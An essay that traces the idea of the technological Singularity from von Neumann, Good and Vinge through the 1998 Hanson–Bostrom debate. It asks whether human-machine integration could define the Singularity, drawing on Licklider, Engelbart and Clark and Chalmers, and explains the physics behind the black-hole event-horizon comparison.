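# Can the Singularity be defined by the merging of human and machine thinking? The argument and its "event horizon"

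## What the Singularity means and the routes proposed to it

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed turning point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and earlier ways of forecasting stop working. Most people who use the word picture a machine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, defines it as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, especially the point at which artificial general intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In a less familiar version, people become so tightly coupled to networks and reasoning aids that the combination outperforms anyone who works without them, so nobody has to build a separate superhuman mind. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry covers both versions, since it includes human intelligence amplified through computer interfaces as well as artificial superintelligence.

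### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase does not mention intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Singularity* (1993), but wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

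The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could presumably design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, though no one did.

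Good wrote about a machine, but his loop needs only a system skilled at whatever makes it smarter. Engineers who use design software to write better design software are in roughly this kind of loop, though they improve much more slowly than their tools. In *Models of Technological Singularity*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly reads Vinge as saying that artificial intelligence, amplified human intelligence or intelligence distributed over a network could each drive the explosion.

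Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni*. His list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes the column as a "first in-print fling" at the subject. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding, a transition he compared to the centre of a black hole. His complaint was partly professional, because a science-fiction writer who took the prediction seriously could no longer write a realistic interstellar future.

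Vinge made the fuller case in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He called the Singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break with the past, and argued for it by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that something able to run trials much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. Vinge offered this as the best analogy he could find, not as a proof.

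### Four routes, two of them through people

Vinge thought the breakthrough could come in several ways, and he took the number of ways as a further reason for confidence that it would come. The 1993 essay has four:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Vinge granted that people disagreed about whether a machine could equal a human at all, but if it could, he had little doubt that more intelligent ones would follow shortly.
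- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge drew his dates from the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades.

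The network and interface routes both join people to machines, but the network route makes the whole assembly superhuman, while the interface route makes the individual user superhuman. Any single user of a network might be no cleverer than before, just as no one employee knows how to do everything a large firm does. The computers and networks also have to wake up, which sounds like an event, whereas the users of intimate interfaces only have to reach the point where someone can reasonably call them superhuman. That judgement needs a standard of comparison, and the natural one is a person working without the networks and tools.

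Vinge called the development of networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and contrasted it with artificial intelligence. AI projects aim to build a separate mind that does the thinking, while IA projects aim to raise people's intellectual abilities by joining them to tools, networks or implants. One of Vinge's own examples is chess. By 1993, chess programs could beat almost all human players, which is an AI result. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out how a person might use a program's strength to play even better. That would be an IA result, though the program might be the same.

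AI and IA differ in whether the system being measured includes the people who use it, so one cannot tell them apart by inspecting the software. Vinge himself said that work on either would often have applications in the other. If the people are included, one measures a coupled system, in which a person or group is judged as one unit with the information networks and reasoning aids they think with. The distinction between IA and biological enhancement is less clear. In a conference talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) listed two ways IA might come about, biological research and the extreme end of human-computer interface research. A drug or genetic change that made people cleverer would be amplification in that broad sense, but it would involve no merging with machines.

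In 1993 Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of doggy living would ever add up to a human insight. The distinction matters for IA because much of what computers give people is speed, in search, calculation and contact with others, so a person equipped with them is arguably just a fast human. Writing in 1998 about copies of human brains running on fast hardware, Vinge conceded that the copies would not become much greater within themselves, but thought that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist.

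### What the word covers

That remark comes from a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Vinge replied to the comments, and the debate then continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, where anyone could join in.

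In a message of 16 September, one of the *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. The creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He added that this left the form of the post-human world entirely open. This displeased Hanson, who had argued earlier in the month that the contentious part of Vinge's view was timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds and a barely imaginable world might arrive over a billion years, whereas Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years. Now it appeared that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the concept. Hanson opened his answer with "Uncle"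 and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

This criticism seems fair, since a sceptic can find little to refute in two claims that hedged. But the looseness has another consequence, which Hanson didn't pursue. Neither claim contains the word "machine", so a group of people with good enough networks and tools could satisfy the first as well as a computer could. If their work then became hard for everyone else to follow, they would also satisfy the second.

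The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, thought that people were using the word "singularity" for at least three separate things. In *Singularity and Predictability*, Bostrom (1998) called them verticality, a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence; and unpredictability, or the prediction horizon, a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Vinge appeared to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, people could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he thought it was worth settling so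 that people would stop talking past one another.

In his reply, Vinge described Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and he told several commentators that nothing in his version had to become infinite. He and Bostrom agreed that molecular manufacturing without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by present standards but would not be a singularity. Bostrom thought that superintelligence without molecular manufacturing might still be one. Superintelligence is therefore the most important part of the singularity for both of them, and they disagreed mainly over how much anyone could foresee afterwards.

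The separation matters when someone asks whether the Singularity has already happened, because people who agree on every fact about the world could still give opposite answers. Someone who means Verticality will look at rates of change, such as the growth of world output (a measure Hanson proposed), and might answer yes during a technological boom even if no superhuman mind exists. Someone who means Superintelligence will compare a system with the best unaided humans, and might answer yes in a year of ordinary growth. Someone who means Unpredictability first has to say who is predicting, since a specialist can usually see further ahead in a field than a layman can.

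Bostrom's second claim poses a further problem for the version that involves people, because it refers to superhuman *artificial* intelligence. Read literally, it rules out a coupled human-machine system, however capable it becomes, because part of the system's intelligence is human. Vinge's first claim does not have this restriction. Anyone who wants to define the Singularity by the merging of human and machine thinking therefore has to use Vinge's wording or drop "artificial" from Bostrom's.

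Later attempts to sort the meanings have mostly added new ones. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine from the literature, including accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the prediction horizon and a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation. The last is probably the closest to human-machine merging. It includes the idea that separate systems can combine into a higher-order one without losing their differences, as cells did in multicellular bodies, and that part or all of humanity might combine in a similar way. Sandberg thought the nine fell into three main groups, which correspond closely to Bostrom's three claims. He placed Vinge under the prediction horizon, as did the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own three schools of thought are described on LessWrong. The category seems slightly odd for Vinge,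 who had written that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity, but Sandberg also observed that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the meanings at once.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge left speed out of his two claims but used it to classify outcomes. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman intelligence takes hours to months, while in a soft takeoff it takes years to decades. In the 2005 talk, he said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He said that even the exact beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be debatable. He hoped for a soft takeoff because an abrupt one would be more like a natural disaster than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning.

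The route to the Singularity and its speed are separate matters in principle, but Vinge connected them. In the September 1998 post, he saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff with AI. He agreed that IA might be slow to develop, but said it might be explosive once it happened and could "sneak up on us" out of research that didn't seem relevant to the public. His third outcome, which he called the null, was that the Singularity doesn't happen "or is not recognizable".

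He also offered betting odds, though he called the exercise foolish. He ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing systems first. He ranked second a scenario in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software. IA tied for third with a scenario from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, which Vinge associated with a very gentle takeoff and later listed under the internet itself coming to life. Five years earlier, he had thought IA was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than pure AI. Both views can be true, since an easier route can still be unlikely to succeed, but he was clearly not certain where merging with machines would lead.

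Vinge treated human-machine integration as a route to superhuman intelligence. People become more closely joined to their machines, and at some stage superhuman intelligence results, but whether it has arrived is a separate question. Defining the Singularity by integration is a stronger proposal. It would mean choosing a level of integration and saying that the Singularity begins when people reach it, whether or not anyone has built a superhuman machine by then.

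## The case for a Singularity through human-machine integration

The case for defining the Singularity by integration draws on computer pioneers of the 1960s, on philosophers of mind and on Vinge himself. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. People already do much of their thinking with things outside their heads.
2. An outside aid that is fast, reliable and trusted enough works as part of the thinker.
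3. A person or group coupled to enough aids of this kind can clearly outperform any unaided human across most intellectual work.
4. So superhuman intelligence can arrive with people inside it, and nobody has to build a separate superhuman mind first.

Anyone who agrees with Vinge that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity should then accept that the Singularity could arrive through human-machine integration. The argument establishes only a possibility, so someone could accept every step and still expect a machine to reach superhuman intelligence first.

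### People already think with outside aids

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described an informal study of his own working habits. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six sets of experimental results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined or measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data and then saw the answer within seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to work on according to whether the clerical labour was feasible.

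Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. But his remark about choosing problems suggests that a better aid saves time and can also change which problems a person is willing to take on.

The computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps, provides better measurements. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a philosophy essay that became the standard argument that thinking can take place partly outside the head, cites them from work by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. They calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all, and not only to move it into place. In those cases, turning the shape on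 the screen replaces turning it in the head.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart described fastening a pencil to a brick and writing with it. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger if he hurried, and it tired his untrained arm. He then imagined a civilisation that had never had a better writing tool. Its commerce and government would keep records in some quite different form, and the effort of writing would discourage people from long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments. The experiment showed only that the brick made writing harder. The effect on a civilisation is conjecture, though it is hard to believe that one could do much mathematics that way.

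Engelbart treated the thinker as a system he called H-LAM/T, which stands for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. In his example, a person writing a short memo might plan and compose it entirely in their head and need equipment only to print and distribute it. For a complicated memo, the same person writes several drafts and revises the plan on paper, so even the planning combines human steps with steps that the artifacts carry out. Engelbart concluded that anyone who operates effectively in a modern culture is already considerably augmented.

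### When an aid becomes part of the thinker

Showing that the pencil or the button can be part of someone's thinking takes a further argument. Clark and Chalmers make one by comparing three ways of playing Tetris. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination, with the button, or, in an imagined future, with a neural implant that works as fast as the button. The implant's work seems to be as much a part of the player's thinking as ordinary imagination is. The button performs the same kind of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skin. But the two sides disagree about whether thinking stops at the skin, so neither can use the button's location to settle the question.

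If this is right, merging with machines does not require surgery. A person and an aid form what Clark and Chalmers call a coupled system when they interact in both directions and jointly govern what the person does. Removing the aid then lowers the person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument from the one about outside processing and calls it more contentious. The case for a Singularity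 through integration doesn't need the argument about beliefs. Superhuman performance depends on what a system can work out, and a calculator can contribute to that whether or not its user has beliefs stored in it.

The required coupling between a person and an aid involves bandwidth (the amount of information that can pass between them in a given time), delay, reliability and trust. One objection is that Inga's memory probably has a much better link to the rest of her brain than Otto's notebook has to his. Clark and Chalmers reply with the case of Lucy, whose biological memory also has a poor link. They argue that she retrieves the address less efficiently but still believes it. They would become reluctant to say so only if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help.

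Vinge put more weight on bandwidth. He thought a direct link into the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. He thought plugging in to the optic trunk might give about a million bits per second, but would take an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. He also suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

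These positions are compatible if the bandwidth a system needs depends on the task. An address is only a few words long, so a slow link is enough to send it. Two parts of a system working on the same half-formed idea have far more to exchange, so over a slow link each would probably work alone most of the time.

Delay matters because some problems have to be solved quickly. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle with a computer of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers. By then the battle is over. Licklider thought that a company president could usually wait for a briefing. A Tetris player can't wait even a second, because pressing a button to rotate a piece saves time only if it is faster than imagining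 the rotation.

By reliability, Clark and Chalmers mean that the aid is generally there when the person needs it. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either, and nobody says that her beliefs disappear then. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an aid that was often missing when it would have been useful.

Trust comes into the four features that, for Clark and Chalmers, make Otto's case a clear one:

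- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers considered three of their criteria crucial and the fourth, past endorsement, arguable. They expected many intermediate cases with no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail several of the criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many more people fit that description now.

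These conditions fit a notebook better than an aid that could make somebody superhuman. Otto's notebook only returns what he has already accepted. An aid that lifts people above the human level has to tell them things they never knew, so its most important contributions fail the condition about past endorsement. Automatic endorsement is also more troubling when the aid is better at the subject than its user, because it starts to resemble obedience. If users check everything instead, the system can go only as fast as they can check. People can sensibly trust a calculator's answers without having seen them before, but they understand roughly what it does and can test it. It is doubtful that the same trust is sensible for reasoning the user can't follow.

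The essay provoked so much argument that Menary (2010) collected responses to it in a book of the same title, *The Extended Mind*. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a tool does not make the tool part of the mind. A cyclist and a bicycle exchange forces continuously, and the cyclist can't race without the bicycle, but the bicycle doesn't become a muscle. Something besides coupling has to make a process cognitive. One candidate is meaning, since brain states arguably have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people interpret them.

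The reply is that Clark and Chalmers never relied on coupling alone, because their argument is about the role a component plays in the whole. The notebook qualifies because it guides Otto's actions the way memory guides Inga's, whereas the bicycle does nothing that a muscle does. The notebook doesn't have to think or understand anything by itself, since no single neuron in Inga's head understands where the museum is either. This seems a good answer to the charge that they confused connection with membership, but it doesn't settle whether the roles are the same. Popple argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that they aren't. Biological remembering reconstructs the past and helps regulate what a person accepts as known, while a notebook just keeps what Otto wrote. This difference is serious for notebooks, but perhaps less so for software that reorganises and checks what it stores.

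The case for a human-machine Singularity can survive even if Adams and Aizawa are right about minds. Engelbart wasn't trying to raise anyone's native intelligence, and he wrote that "what possesses the amplified intelligence" is the whole H-LAM/T system. One can measure how well such a system performs without deciding whether the computer is part of a mind. But if the intelligence belongs to the system, the user may not have become superhuman, just as a crane operator doesn't become stronger by lifting ten tons. Vinge supposed that intimate interfaces would make the users themselves superhuman.

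### Whether a coupled system can exceed any unaided human

Licklider hoped that people and computers together would "think as no human brain has ever thought", because they are good at different things. People are slow and make errors, but they have many channels active at once and can change their plans when new information arrives. The computers of his day were fast and accurate but could do only one or a few elementary things at a time. He therefore wanted people to set goals, propose hypotheses, make final judgements and handle rare situations that no program had provided for. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results. Software now also proposes hypotheses and judges results, so this division of labour is dated, but his reasoning still works as long as each side does something better than the other.

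Vinge claimed in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. The claim is plausible, but he described no trial, and it doesn't prove much. Psychologists design those tests for people working alone, so using a reference library changes the test somewhat. Getting the maximum score would also be a much smaller achievement than outperforming the best people at most intellectual work.

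Engelbart's account of skills partly answers the worry that aids only make people faster. He asked readers to imagine a typewriter with a pen-like attachment that could copy passages from old drafts. A writer with this machine could write down thoughts in any order and quickly compile a tidier draft when they became too tangled. That would make it practical to follow more complicated trains of thought, which would make more elaborate working methods worthwhile. Speeding up a low-level skill can therefore lead people to reorganise the higher ones that depend on it. Word processors have this effect, but it is limited, since people who use them are still recognisably doing what writers did before.

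Vinge thought strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech and writing, and he wondered what would happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged". Neither Licklider nor Engelbart described anything like that. Their examples support the claim that coupled systems can do much better work than unaided people, but they don't show that enough coupling produces a different kind of mind.

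Groups are a more convincing example. In the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan observed that reportedly no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, although companies produce both. The members of these companies use language, writing and prices rather than any exotic interface. Vinge wanted to improve on such groups by treating a team joined by a local network as a "combination organism" and designing something like rules of order for it. The team's software could keep the group's attention on the problem and separate each member's expertise from questions of ego. Still, a company that can build an airliner may be worse than a good novelist at writing a novel, so success on large projects doesn't show that groups are better than individuals at most intellectual work.

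The comparison also depends on what counts as an unaided human. Engelbart counted language and training among the means of augmentation. Compared with a person who has neither, anyone who can do long division on paper is already superhuman, so the Singularity would have happened thousands of years ago. The claim is much more interesting if the unaided human is an educated person with a pencil and no computer. None of these writers proves this version, but it is hard to see what would stop a well-organised group with good enough machines from outperforming such a person to the degree the claim requires.

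### Keeping people inside the system

A system could outperform every unaided human without giving people a meaningful role. Licklider distinguished human-machine symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, which J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplied all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. In the second, found in some large computer-centred systems, the operators mainly did the work that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

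One can adapt Clark and Chalmers's idea of taking away the aid to test whether people still contribute to the combined thinking. In a real partnership, removing either the computer or the person makes the work worse. If removing the person makes no difference, the machine is superhuman on its own and the person is only a spectator, so the Singularity has come through AI rather than through integration.

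Licklider expected people to pass this kind of test only for a time. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he proposed symbiosis for the "fairly long interim" before that. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. A Singularity through integration needs only such an interim. If people were still contributing when the system first became superhuman, the Singularity would have begun with them as part of that system, even if machines replaced them ten years later.

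Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993) gives people a more lasting place, as parts of a global organism. The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*. By his account, Stock argues that human activities have become so specialised and closely linked over the last century that together they form a living thing, with minds, libraries and data banks as its memory and travellers, post and electronic messages as its nervous system. Moravec found this convincing but thought Stock greatly overstated the long-term importance of the human form. Automation was already squeezing people out of productive work, and Moravec expected unmodified humans would not remain competitive components for long. They could hope for a comfortable retirement, or for help in "restructuring ourselves into something more useful".

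Moravec's objection is mainly about how long people would remain useful, and he gave no dates for when they would stop. It defeats the case for a Singularity through integration only if machines can do without people before the combination becomes superhuman. Vinge had a reason to expect the combination to become superhuman first. He wrote that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building up from ourselves ought to be easier than working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. He cited biological precedents, including the biologist Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism is a great driving force in evolution and A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. But if Cairns-Smith is right, biological life eventually managed without the crystals, so his example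 also supports Moravec's objection.

Max More, another commentator in Hanson's 1998 debate, thought better integration of human and machine was the most likely route to superintelligence, and he expected such superintelligence to become widespread quickly. This mattered because he thought the effect on the world would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, so one or a few would not speed up overall development very much. He didn't explain why integration would spread, but a plausible reason is that billions of potential users already exist, with jobs and employers willing to pay for better tools. He still denied that the result would be a Singularity.

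Vinge was less sure that everyone would benefit. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Whether More or the reviewer is right probably depends on the type of aid, since an employer can give software to a whole workforce much faster than surgeons can operate on each worker's brain.

### What would count as having arrived

Licklider's symbiosis arrives when computers help people formulate problems as well as solve them, quickly enough to take part in the thinking. He said this would require computers that share their time among many users, larger and better-organised memories, languages in which people could specify goals instead of individual steps, and better displays and controls. He thought a computer would need to recognise about 2,000 words for speech at a truly symbiotic level. Engineers met most of these requirements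 long ago, so by that standard the symbiosis has arrived. He also hoped for thinking beyond anything a human brain has done, a more demanding goal, but gave no test for it.

Engelbart's project has no defined endpoint. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined success as a greater ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. This definition allows systems to be compared, but any improvement counts, including the pencil. He thought that people had, in a real sense, been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries by improving their means of augmentation.

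Vinge's threshold was superhuman intelligence itself. He thought that the use of the Internet as a combined human-machine tool was progressing faster than his other IA projects and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would already have broken down under their own complexity if the people who ran them had not had help from the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. On this route, the Singularity would presumably arrive when the network and its users clearly outperformed any unaided person at most intellectual work, not only at fixing computers.

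According to Stock, Metaman already exists, so its arrival as an organism can't mark a future Singularity. Stock suggests that Metaman may eventually develop a kind of planetary consciousness, and that later stage might mark one. But a planet could conceivably have consciousness without superior intelligence, or the reverse.

The idea of a global brain, which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has developed, faces a similar difficulty. As *The Global Superorganism* recounts, people have compared society to an organism since at least Aristotle, with the army as its immune system and the government as its brain. If a government is enough to count as a global brain, then one has existed since ancient times, or at most requires a world government. A global brain would mark a Singularity only if people and their networks together solved problems that no unaided person could, across most kinds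 of intellectual work.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that the non-biological part of our intelligence will come to predominate, which still makes the machines part of us. Whether it predominates depends on what one counts. The non-biological part of an accountant's work with a spreadsheet already predominates by an enormous margin if one counts arithmetical operations, but it may not if one counts decisions. The non-biological proportion can also rise because people leave more of the thinking to software, without the combined system becoming any more capable. The further it rises, the closer the merger comes to the arrangement that Licklider refused to call a symbiosis, in which people are there mainly to help the machine.

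## The event horizon comparison and the dispute over prediction

None of these standards fixes an exact moment of arrival, and writers on the Singularity have often compared the crossing to passing an event horizon instead. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no signal from inside it can get out. Writers have meant quite different things by the comparison, and the physics supports some of their meanings much better than others.

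### The physics of the horizon

The simplest black hole has no electric charge, does not rotate and has nothing falling into it. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, its horizon is a sphere of radius

$$r = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the mass of the hole and $c$ is the speed of light. A hole with the mass of the Sun has a horizon about 3 kilometres in radius, and one with the mass of the Earth would have a horizon of about 9 millimetres. The hole at the centre of our galaxy has the mass of roughly four million Suns, which gives a radius of about 12 million kilometres.

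By coincidence, Newton's physics gives the same formula for the radius at which the escape velocity, $\sqrt{2GM/r}$, equals the speed of light. In Newton's physics, light sent outward from just inside that radius would travel some way past it before falling back, so someone nearby could still see it. In general relativity, even light aimed straight outward from inside the horizon ends up nearer the centre. Nothing travels faster than light, so nothing else can escape either.

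Falling through the horizon can be uneventful. The danger to a traveller comes from the tidal force, the difference between gravity's pull on the head and on the feet. At a horizon of radius $r$, this difference is about $c^2L/r^2$ for a traveller of height $L$, so it is weaker at a bigger hole. For someone two metres tall, it is about two billion times the Earth's surface gravity at a hole of the Sun's mass, but about one ten-thousandth of it at the hole in the centre of the galaxy. Only small holes tear travellers apart near the horizon, so a short web note, *The event horizon is near*, is wrong to say that this happens to anyone who gets near one. At a large hole, the traveller crosses the horizon at a definite time by their own watch, with nothing local to mark the crossing. In the hole at the centre of the galaxy, they would then reach the middle within about a minute, and a bigger hole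 would allow them longer.

A distant observer never sees the traveller cross the event horizon. Light from the traveller takes longer and longer to escape the black hole's gravity and arrives redder and fainter, so the traveller seems to slow down near the horizon and then fade. Light emitted at or inside the horizon never reaches the observer.

The horizon's position depends on the whole future. Physicists define the event horizon as the boundary between places from which light will eventually get far away and places from which it never will. Suppose a lamp flashes just outside the radius $2GM/c^2$. If nothing else happens, the light escapes. But if a heavy shell of matter collapses onto the black hole before the light gets clear, the light never escapes, and the lamp was inside the event horizon when it flashed, even though the shell had not yet arrived. The formula $2GM/c^2$ therefore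 gives the right position only if the mass never changes, and no local measurement can locate the horizon.

A black hole's event horizon limits what outsiders can observe, but physicists can still predict what happens there. Their equations describe a traveller's passage through the horizon and most of the fall that follows. The equations fail at the singularity inside, where the calculated curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down", but he was describing the singularity, not the horizon.

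### Three uses of one image

The event horizon can stand for at least three things when applied to history. It can be the point beyond which people living before it can't predict events, the last moment when they could turn back, or a boundary they cross without noticing because nothing around them changes at the time.

A change can be irreversible, unpredictable or unnoticed without being all three. A diver who has left the board can't turn back, but anyone who knows the height can predict when the diver will hit the water. Nobody can usefully forecast the weather for a particular day three months from now, but nothing irreversible has to happen that day. People fall asleep without noticing the moment, but they wake up again.

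The event horizon comparison is probably most often used to mean a limit on prediction, which is the meaning physics supports least. No signal from the future reaches anyone today, so in that sense every future date is already behind a horizon, but astronomers can still forecast eclipses centuries ahead because their models keep working. Prediction reaches a real limit only where the models fail, which in a black hole happens at the singularity rather than at the event horizon. Also, nothing that falls into a black hole can get back out, whereas superhuman people or machines could presumably tell everyone else what they were doing.

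The point of no return is a better match for the event horizon. Both depend on the future, since whether a society has passed such a point depends on what people do later. If governments dismantle a technology twenty years from now, the society has not passed the point of no return today, and no measurement made today could settle the question.

In the 1998 email debate among Finney and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that "we passed the point of no return in 1996". He thought that with support on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities in about ten years, using a substantial fraction of the Internet's computers. If he was right, humanity already had the resources for a Singularity, even if technology outside his own field stood still. But having the resources doesn't make a Singularity inevitable, so he needed a further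 argument to show that people could no longer avoid one.

The unmarked crossing suits human-machine integration best of the three, since people who gradually acquire better aids may feel much the same from one day to the next. But it doesn't carry over automatically, because a falling traveller has nothing to detect at the horizon, while a group of people who have become superhuman should in principle be able to tell by comparing their work with that of unaided people.

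### How the black hole came into the subject

Vinge said that the phrase "technological singularity" came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled reasoning that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be different, and the results would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. This argument for unknowability is weaker if the superhuman system includes people, since part of the impetus would still be theirs. People outside the system could still find it hard to follow.

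Vinge introduced the black hole comparison in his *Omni* column the following January, calling the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He therefore originally compared the Singularity to the centre, where physicists' models do fail, and he meant a limit on understanding. He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, with just enough progress afterwards to keep the world intelligible.

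Later writers often moved the comparison to the event horizon, and some credited it to the wrong essay. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* quotes an article that appears to attribute it to Vinge's 1993 essay and puts the singularity "at the edge of a black hole", which is its horizon. A commenter on an internet forum correctly objected that the 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the failure of foresight by writing that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to the post-human world. His other physical image was a shock wave in a compressible flow, which moves closer as one accelerates through the critical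 speed.

Vinge used something like a horizon in his fiction. The Long Now Foundation credits him with applying the black hole metaphor to human events, and describes *Across Realtime*, which joins three stories he wrote in the mid-1980s. While its characters are sealed outside time in devices called "bobbles", civilisation and the rest of humanity disappear. The central mystery is what happened to everybody. The characters are like the distant observer, who sees people approach the horizon but never cross it.

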